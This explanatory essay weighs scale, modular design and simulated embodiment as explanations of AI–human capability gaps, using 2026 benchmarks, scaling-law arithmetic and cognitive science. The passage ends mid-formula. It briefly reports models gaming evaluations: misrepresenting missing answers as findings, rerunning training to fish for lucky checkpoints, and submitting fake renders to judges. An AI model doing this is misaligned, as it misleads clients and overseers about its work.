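# Scale, Specialised Modules or Simulated Bodies: Three Explanations of the Gaps Between AI and Human Abilities

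## Which gaps remain, and what the three explanations say

By late 2026 the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems outdo nearly everyone at much of mathematics and programming, but people are still better at everyday physical tasks, at learning something new from a little practice, and at work whose goal nobody has spelled out in advance. Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text. A *capability gap* is a task or a way of learning in which people still score higher, need less data or are more reliable than such systems. Researchers disagree about why the gaps persist. One explanation is that the systems need more computation and data. Another is that they need separate parts for separate functions, and a third is that they need to learn by acting through a body in a realistic simulated world.

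AI systems are at their strongest in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that a computer program checked the proof and that the physicists OpenAI appointed to examine it affirmed the checked version. Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

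The gap is different in paid office work, where AI has improved very fast but still fails most projects. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed, consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the projects span 23 fields, including architecture, 3D modelling and audio production, and that they took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about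 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Where people still do better

Some of the gaps are in performance, meaning that a person does better work than a model on the same assignment. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models assignments from their own work at the research organisation Epoch AI and graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of that standard on average, but every assignment would have needed revision or outright rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under study. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a house style from examples. A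 month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, named in the title, and found that none met the standard for employees.

AI failures are often hard to describe as a missing skill. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously demanding literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, into an engaging website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model's taste or his own vague instructions, and the same uncertainty affects most tests of open-ended work.

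Research offers a cleaner test, because a better training method produces a better score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a technique for the later stages of a language model's training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal running time the figure falls to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. In its working notes, Fable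 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model).

Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still fell short of its result, which suggests that they are weak at carrying out ideas as well as having them. Other groups have seen a similar pattern. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computation, and had the papers' authors grade the output. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In a research exercise that the company Prime Intellect ran with agents cut off from the internet, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical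 primer*, a British government guide from November 2026, says that AI companies delegate a great deal of research work to agents, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

A gap in learning, unlike a gap in performance, concerns *sample efficiency*, which is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based adventure game. Models received the rules and a list of the cards, played the same segment up to 30 times, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models could experiment early without penalty. Their scores did not rise, and all the models stayed far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

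The player can build a deck in each game, and the strongest deck may be worth twice as much as the weakest, but the models tried few of the available types. They also kept taking avoidable damage. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of it per round, compared with about 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although Epoch AI has since improved the guide and seen a larger effect.

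This evidence is limited. The human figure comes from one player's recollection of one recent game, and nobody has yet measured how quickly beginners improve. Mastering the game can take a person dozens of attempts. The models date from the first half of 2026. The test therefore shows that these models did not learn from 30 games, but not how many games a typical person would need to pull ahead. New generations of models can still improve quickly at games, though that isn't the same as a model learning on the job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

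Other gaps are in reliability, where a system works in the conditions its builders tuned it for but fails when those conditions change. For example, because human judging is expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated them on the work of older models. 新智元 reports that when these judges graded newer models, they overestimated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. The ranking stayed roughly right. One likely reason for the overestimates is that flawed work is harder to reject when it looks plausible. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake rendered images that a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

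Everyday physical skill is another gap, and it combines all of these difficulties. A household robot has to do a chore well, learn it without thousands of failed attempts, and repeat it in a kitchen with different cupboards. People who claim that AI has nearly reached general intelligence tend to leave out physical skill. Mollick, for example, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer.

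### How a neural network learns

The three explanations disagree about what to change in how AI systems are built, so some background on neural networks is useful. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. It takes in text or images as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and produces a prediction. A large model has many billions of parameters.

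At the start the parameters are random and the predictions worthless. Training improves them with examples, the *training data*. For a language model an example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The network assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and the error is −ln *p*. If the network gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The training program then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves each one a little in the helpful direction. In symbols,

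θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the list of those sensitivities and η for the size of the step. Repeated over an enormous quantity of text, this procedure yields grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, though nobody writes any of them in by hand.

*Computation* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and to produce its answers. Training takes more computation when there are more parameters or examples, and answering takes more when the model works through a long chain of reasoning first. *Scale* refers to parameters, data and computation together.

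Prediction is only part of modern training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model receives a score, called a reward, for what it tries, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. This suits mathematics and programming very well, because a machine can easily check a proof or run a test millions of times. It works much less well for charts and websites, because computers have more trouble judging whether a chart is cluttered or a website is dull. An AI judge that inflates scores threefold would be a poor source of rewards, since a model could earn them with work that only looks finished. Part of the unevenness of AI abilities in 2026 may come from this difference in what computers can check, and each of the three explanations has to allow for it.

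The last concept is *inductive bias*, an assumption in a learning system that makes some solutions easier to find than others. Some image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn separately to recognise a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner. The network needs fewer examples if the assumption fits the problem, but a poor fit makes learning harder. Every network has some inductive bias, because somebody chose its design. Kriuk (2026) writes in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that a typical applied project rarely involves fewer than fifty such human decisions, and points out that the transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps the same basic structure even when the problem calls for something far simpler.

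### What each explanation counts as missing

According to the explanation from scale, general-purpose networks already learn the right kinds of things and will learn the rest with more parameters, more and broader data, and more computation. Kriuk rejects this view but fairly states its strong form, which is that the structure of general intelligence is hidden in the regularities of large and varied data, and a large enough model will extract it. Kriuk concedes that scale has greatly widened the range of tasks a model can handle, but objects that people still have to redesign, retune and prompt the model whenever the task changes.

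According to the explanation from modules, AI systems lack structure. A *module* is a part of a system with its own function and a narrow connection to the other parts, such as a memory or a planner. A *monolithic network*, whose designers did not divide it in this way, has to learn any such division from data. On this view that is wasteful at best, and good built-in divisions would let a system learn from fewer examples and recombine what it knows. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points to a related 2017 proposal by Lake and colleagues that a human-like learner must start with capacities for intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and combining parts into wholes. An innate capacity need not be a separate module, but both remedies give the learner a stronger inductive bias.

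According to the simulated-bodies explanation, AI models lack a kind of experience, because a model that learns from recorded text never pushes an object and senses what happens. *Simulated embodiment* would provide this experience by having the model learn through a virtual body whose actions change what it senses next. The philosophical argument for this approach concerns *grounding*, the link between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for. Bakshi contrasts human concepts, which grow out of sensing and moving, with a model's symbols, which may connect only to other symbols.

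The three explanations account for the same failure differently, as the board game shows. A defender of scale can note, as Epoch AI does, that focused training would plausibly raise the scores and that companies have probably not bothered to do it. A defender of modules can reply that the need for such training supports their own view, because the models could write notes but did not use them to play better, as one would expect of a system with no part responsible for learning from recent experience. The result is harder to explain on the embodied view, because the models were already acting and seeing the consequences, and this did not help them. A defender of that view has to say that the acting must happen during training, while the parameters can still change, or that the game offers too little to learn from.

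The three approaches can be combined. For example, a very large network could have a separate memory and train in a simulated house. Different gaps may also have different explanations. Scale might be enough for freelance work, while learning from a few trials might require a different structure and physical skill might require a body. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, makes the much stronger claim that general intelligence is subject to 23 separate constraints, so that progress on one cannot substitute for progress on another. Bakshi defends this claim by philosophical argument and offers five predictions for others to test, but it should not carry much weight until someone tests them.

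Combining the approaches makes the evidence hard to interpret. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1%, with Claude Fable 5 setting the July score. 新智元 lists three changes behind that score. The model was new. The *harness*, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act, now included a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repair. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. More computation counts as scale, and a separate critic looks a lot like a module, so both camps can claim the result. Deciding between them would take a *matched comparison*, an experiment that holds computation, data and parameter count equal and changes one factor.

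### What researchers thought in 2025

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. This gives critics of the scaling explanation some support, but the survey came before the Remote Labor Index and the Yang–Mills proof. When the index appeared later that year, the best agent failed more than 97% of the projects, and the proof came after that. Respondents who had seen the results of late 2026 might answer differently.

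Researchers who doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence might still doubt it. General intelligence is a higher bar than mathematics or freelance design, and failures to learn from practice are the kind of problem they had in mind. The question has also become harder to answer because "current methods" have changed. Researchers could agree on every fact about an agent with a built-in critic and still disagree about whether it is a scaled-up version of what existed in 2025.

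## The case for more scale and data

Defenders of scale often argue that the sceptics in the 2025 survey had many predecessors who turned out to be wrong. The best-known version of this argument is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. Building in expert knowledge helps over the few years a research project lasts, so researchers keep doing it. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method running on far more powerful machines later overtakes theirs.

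Sutton gives four examples. Chess researchers spent years encoding what strong players understand, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers should "build in only the meta-methods", meaning search and learning, and let the system discover the rest.

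Sutton's four success stories are not a fair sample of AI research, and the last is less clear-cut than the others. The winning vision networks kept one built-in assumption, the use of the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. The examples therefore count against building in detailed knowledge, but they are compatible with a few very general biases. Sutton's advice is also not specific to text. A robot that learned by trial and error in a simulator would fit it as well as a language model does, so the history is more of a problem for the case for modules than for the case for simulated bodies.

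Simpler methods can still catch up with more elaborate ones when computation is plentiful. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods in more than 1,200 training runs, on tasks from simulated movement to mathematics. One method trains an additional network, a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going, and the simpler method does not. When computation was scarce, the critic saved enough attempts to justify the extra computation it required. When computation was plentiful, the simpler method could match the critic's results while using less of it, although it needed larger batches of attempts to do so on longer and more complex tasks.

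### How a general learner could find its own machinery

Sutton explains why researchers should stop designing parts, but not why a network would find the parts it needs. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) tries to explain this. The essay is a response to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word, yet the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, an ability nobody had designed into it.

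Branwen's *strong scaling hypothesis* is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger versions on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data at once. Branwen contrasts this with a weak hypothesis, attributed to the company DeepMind, that computation matters a great deal but researchers must still reconstruct the brain module by module.

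The argument for the strong version starts from the tendency of neural networks to take shortcuts. A network learning arithmetic can memorise a table of sums, and for a few thousand sums the table is simpler than a general method of addition. But a table of all the sums in text from the whole internet would be enormous, while the method stays the same size, so training eventually favours the method. Branwen reports a similar switch in video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, but with thousands of levels they began to cope with new ones.

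On this view, if a task requires a memory or a planner, a network will develop something that works as one. The formation of specialised parts during training, without anyone designing them, is called *emergent modularity*. Language is the most persuasive example, because systems acquire a lot of linguistic knowledge even when people put none into them. An excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) describes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that systems work much better without built-in linguistic knowledge.

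Branwen also explains why a small drop in prediction error can matter. Random guessing gives a prediction error of 8 bits per character of text. A model that has learned only how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, and one that has learned which words go together reaches about 2. People reach about 0.7. The remaining improvements are tiny on average but hard to achieve. Always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing, reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story reduces it by even less. A model that matched human performance would have to understand nearly everything people write about.

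Branwen admits that this conclusion is conditional. Perfect prediction would require understanding, but training may not achieve it with the text and machines that exist. Before GPT-3, Branwen found the argument too much like "a magic trick". GPT-3 made it more believable because prediction error kept falling as expected at a much larger model size. Whether designed parts could do the same work more efficiently is a separate question that depends on how their advantage changes as models grow.

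### The scaling law and its floor

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or computation grow. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the average error on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words in the training data. The term A/N^a is the error that comes from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the error from having too little data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. E is what remains however large the model and the data become. It reflects the unpredictability of text itself, since nobody can be certain how a stranger's sentence will end.

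Suppose E = 1.7, A and B are both 400, and a and b are both 0.3. These are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not measurements. Because 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the model term, and each tenfold increase in text halves the data term.

| Parameters | Training words | Model term | Data term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.90 |
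| 10 billion | 100 billion | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.85 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each row takes a hundred times as much computation as the row above. The error falls by 0.60, then 0.30, then 0.15, and it can never go below 1.7. The model in the top row typically gives the right word a probability of about 5.5%, compared with about 16% for the model in the bottom row and 18% for a perfect model.

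Researchers no longer rely on the early published scaling-law fits. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that model size should grow much faster than data. Their exponents, as reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), imply that ten times the computation calls for a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. But in 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same pace, or about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computation.

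Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that neither paper tested its predictions on larger models. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 2024 and also fitted rules for training settings such as the size of each learning step. A routine, more than a new formula, has therefore replaced the early fits. Developers run cheap experiments with their own data and methods, fit a curve, and use it to plan the expensive run. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as regularities within a controlled set of experiments and warns against treating them as universal laws.

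Even with a perfect forecast of a model's error, we would still not know what the model will be able to do. In 2020, Branwen estimated how far GPT-3's successor might cut the error, but answered "I don't know" to the question of which abilities that would bring.

### Newer ways to spend computation

Companies now spend a growing share of computation on things other than learning to predict text. One is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and here the best measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's work by one AI chip, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The share of problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

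R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C is the computation used so far, C_half is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. In their best recipe, s was about 2. At that value, using three times C_half brings 90% of the possible gain, so all further computation can add only the remaining 10%.

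Khatri and colleagues used the curve to predict the results of the second 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run from the first 50,000, and the prediction matched closely. They also found that letting the model write longer chains of reasoning slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling on its performance. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. A defender of scale can therefore respond to a flattening curve by starting again with a bigger model. However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve mainly measures improvement on problems similar to those in training, though scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose.

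Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, counting a win whenever one agent outscored another on the same level. Ten times the computation added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, the agent with more training should therefore do better on roughly four levels in five. The trend held when they extrapolated it a hundredfold. Average game scores did not extrapolate in this way, so whether progress looks steady depends a good deal on the measure. In Craftax, the best model size sometimes shrank as computation grew, which is one reason they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

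Reinforcement learning also produces *synthetic data*, meaning training material that models generate themselves. In Go, an early success, a program plays itself, the rules determine who won, and every game is new data. In mathematics, the model writes many attempted solutions and a checker marks them. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on roughly 52,000 problems, with repeated passes and 16 attempts per problem in each pass, so the model wrote most of what it learned from. This makes it hard to separate the effects of synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and it means that the checker limits the quality of the data.

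A model can also use more computation when answering, usually by reasoning for longer. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to achieve the same gain as 100 times more reasoning. Ord thinks that reinforcement learning improved models so quickly only because companies had started from very little. Khatri and colleagues report that, for one well-known DeepSeek model, reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much computation as the initial training. A 10,000-fold increase from there would require 375 times as much computation as the initial training.

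Epoch AI, replying to Ord, agrees with much of this but notes that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that a given level of ability quickly becomes cheaper. Stewart, in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. This is a fair reply about cost, but it doesn't address the ratio itself.

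Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving with more reasoning per task than they ever used in training. If so, the amount of reasoning they practised with doesn't limit how much they can use. This would matter for open-ended projects, which can run far longer than any training exercise.

The newest option is to have many agents work together. Ord considers OpenAI's swarms, including one of 1,200 agents, extremely capable, but leaves open how their capability grows with the number of agents. Ord also asks whether a model gains as much from ten times more text to think in as a person gains from ten times more time. We would learn a lot about the gap in open-ended work from the answer, perhaps more than from another mathematics score.

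### Whether forecasters expected a limit too soon

Critics have often predicted that these gains would soon run out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

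The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had already reached 40% a year earlier. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better software around agents would keep driving progress until 2028, and so far all four have.

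Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress are strong evidence against the view that progress would stall in 2025 or 2026. They are weaker evidence for the scaling explanation, because the forecasts covered progress as a whole and only some of that progress came from scale. Forecasters also underestimated progress most on tasks with checkable answers, and they were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Some people expected too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the numerical forecasts in their own very fast scenario and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

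### Why a rising trend doesn't reveal its cause

A defender of modules could accept every number in Todd's review, because AI progress as a whole comes from the same mixture of causes that makes the Remote Labor Index hard to interpret.

Better record-keeping would not fully solve this problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help more as computation grows, and illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a new design helps as much as multiplying computation by 1.1 in a small training run, but by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company adopts the design and makes the larger run. If it measured the design's benefit in the small run, it would attribute nearly all of the improvement to scale. If it measured the benefit in the large run, it would attribute a factor of four to the design. Both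 measurements are correct, so there is no single true share for each ingredient.

The same problem arises with a real trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that an index of the best models' abilities began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models accounted for that change. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025, which many people attributed to AI agents helping to write Anthropic's code. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had simply started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The curve fits both explanations, although the first credits better research tools and the second a new use of computation.

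Controlled experiments give better evidence. When Khatri and colleagues made the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precise, the estimated ceiling on its performance rose from 52% to 61% of problems. That is a large gain from a small technical fix, with no extra scale. In their finished recipe, the same fix made little difference to the smaller model but helped the larger one. Findings like this are evidence against the crude view that companies need only buy more chips, but they don't refute Sutton, who never claimed that all general methods are equally good.

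### Text, learning from little and open-ended work

The most familiar objection to the scaling explanation is that text is running out. If data must grow at the same pace as the model, a hundredfold increase in computation requires ten times as much text, and a company that has already used most of the good text on the internet can't find ten times more. In the worked example, a company limited to 10 billion words could not get its error below 2.1, however large its model.

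Defenders reply that newer uses of computation don't need much new text. Khatri and colleagues kept improving their model on a fixed set of problems, and FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in nine months, when the supply of human writing can't have grown much. Their argument seems right for mathematics and programming, but it is less reassuring for knowledge that people rarely write down and computers can't easily check, such as how to fold a shirt. Recordings from robots might help there, if performance improves with more recordings as it has with more text.

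People also learn from far less data than models do. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would need almost 1,400 years to hear the 10 billion words in the top row of the table, yet children learn to talk in a few years. Branwen's answer is that the large-scale training happens only once. A model that has learned many tasks acquires good expectations about new ones, and then needs few examples. Some evidence supports this. A larger model needs fewer words than a smaller one to reach the same error, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, and less reinforcement learning to reach the same score. But these comparisons are only between models. The models that failed to improve at Epoch AI's board game had all the broad training that Branwen asks for. Although that test was limited, their failure is a real problem for the scaling explanation.

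The hardest objection to answer is that AI improves most on tasks where a computer can check the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to the research papers by AI agents that expert reviewers rejected. Sceptics can also give a theoretical reason to expect unevenness. In a January 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans, as summarised by the economics website Econlib, more scale raises average quality but leaves surprising errors in place, and users tend to run into those errors where they most need help.

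Defenders of scale can partly answer this by pointing to the Remote Labor Index, where scores have also risen steeply even though people, not a program, judge the projects. A gap can still widen while both sides improve, but to show that this one is growing, Kapoor and colleagues would need results on open-ended tasks over time. So far they have only their first results, with more evaluations planned. Better judges may also help. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the quality of the reward as another use for computation, alongside the size of the model and the number of attempts. But nobody has shown that putting more computation into judges produces good taste in research as reliably as it produces correct proofs.

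### What the scaling explanation predicts

If the gaps are due to insufficient scale, curves from small training runs should keep predicting the results of much larger ones. It would count against this explanation if several companies, with good data and well-chosen settings, all got results far below their own forecasts. A single disappointing run would be weak evidence, because training goes wrong for many reasons, and even the orderly results in Craftax included a stretch in which the best model size shrank.

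Larger models of the same general design should also need less practice at unfamiliar tasks. Earthborne Rangers is a good test of this, as long as companies don't train on it. Branwen said that broad training would produce the ability to learn from little practice. It would not be doing so if the next two or three generations of models still gained nothing from 30 games while human beginners improved over the same number.

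Finally, if scale explains the gaps, open-ended work should improve with computation, even if it lags behind mathematics. A tenfold increase in computation for training and reasoning would count against this explanation if it raised scores on checkable tasks but reviewers rejected the agents' research papers as often as before. The test would be fair only if the reviewers kept the same standard and the agents kept the same harness.

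## The case for separate specialised modules

Defenders of modules doubt that a large network will reliably develop the parts it needs, at least with a reasonable amount of data. They would rather decide in advance which parts a system has and what information passes between them. Their oldest arguments come from the study of the mind.

### Fodor, Minsky and the evidence from aphasia

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its best-known form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Each of Fodor's modules handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has no access to most of what a person knows. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the part of the mind that judges length has no access to the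 measurement.

Fodor's book supports modular AI less than this suggests. It limits modules to perception, language and a few similar systems. Deciding what to believe is different, because anything a person knows might be relevant. A fact about plants could in principle settle a question in astronomy. Fodor concluded that general reasoning is not modular and doubted that anyone would explain it soon. The book therefore supports a separate vision system but not a separate planner, and its support for modular AI is weakest for open-ended work.

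Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, went further in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he described the whole mind as a collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent. In his example of a child stacking blocks, a process called Builder switches on Add, which switches on Find, Get and Put, and none of them understands what a tower is. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence*, an essay that draws on both books, explains that Minsky distrusted central reasoning systems like Fodor's because a part that does all the understanding still needs explaining. But Minsky's book consists mostly of one-page sketches and contains little evidence that the mind works this way.

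Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues provide better evidence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguished knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using it to reason, follow a situation or guess what someone else is thinking. They argued that language models had nearly mastered the rules but were inconsistent at these uses. One would expect this if training on text produces something like the brain's language areas and not much else.

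Part of their evidence comes from people with aphasia, who have lost some or all of their language, usually through a stroke. Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men with extensive damage around the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men had severe trouble with grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, which have a nested structure rather like a sentence's. In other studies, people with severe aphasia have worked out the causes of events and recognised other people's mistaken beliefs.

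This is good evidence that an adult can reason without much language. But the three men had spoken normally for most of their lives, so they may have needed language to learn to reason. This matters for AI because the dispute there is mainly about learning.

A machine may not need the same divisions as a brain. Brains have to keep their wiring short and run on about 20 watts, constraints that a data centre doesn't face. A specialised brain region also doesn't have to be innate. Literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds especially to written words, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, so a region for reading is very unlikely to have evolved. Learning to read must have produced the specialisation, and defenders of scale expect training to do the same in large networks. Mahowald and colleagues themselves accept that a language model's specialised parts might emerge in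 training.

Computer code is a difficult case for anyone who wants AI to copy the brain. Ivanova and colleagues (2020) found that people reading code rely mainly on brain areas that deal with demanding problems in general, and much less on the language areas. Language models write excellent code with the same network they use for English, so programming doesn't require this separation, even if the brain benefits from it.

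### The argument from combinations

A better argument for modules concerns sample efficiency and doesn't depend on brains. Suppose a robot must handle objects that differ in five properties, such as shape, weight and material, and each property has ten possibilities. There are then 100,000 combinations, and a system that learned each one separately would need at least that many examples. A system with one part for each property has only 50 possibilities to learn, provided that it can combine the parts' answers correctly. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of parts met in training *compositional generalisation*.

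The example exaggerates the advantage, because a monolithic network doesn't treat every combination as unrelated to the others. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites a more careful version of the argument. In controlled tests, a modular network can learn from a fixed number of examples however many inputs the task has, as long as its parts match the structure of the task. This condition is hard to meet for a task like housework because nobody has a list of its parts, whereas the designer of a test knows the test's structure.

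### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out the most detailed plan for a modular AI system, which would have six parts. LeCun invented the convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition for many years, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

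| Part | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | The task | Settings for the other parts |
| Perception | Images and other sensor signals | An estimate of the current state of the world |
| World model | That state and a proposed series of actions | The states that would probably follow |
| Cost | A current or predicted state | A number, higher for worse states |
| Memory | States and their costs | Those records, when other parts need them |
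| Actor | The predicted costs | A better proposal or, after the search, an action |

A *world model* predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes LeCun, who defined it on a podcast as allowing an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions."

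Suppose the task is to move a glass from the edge of a table to a shelf. The configurator sets perception to track the glass and ignore the wallpaper. The actor proposes a quick sideways grab, the world model predicts that the glass will fall, and the cost part returns a high number. The actor then looks for a better series of actions. In symbols, it chooses a₀, …, a_T−1 to minimise

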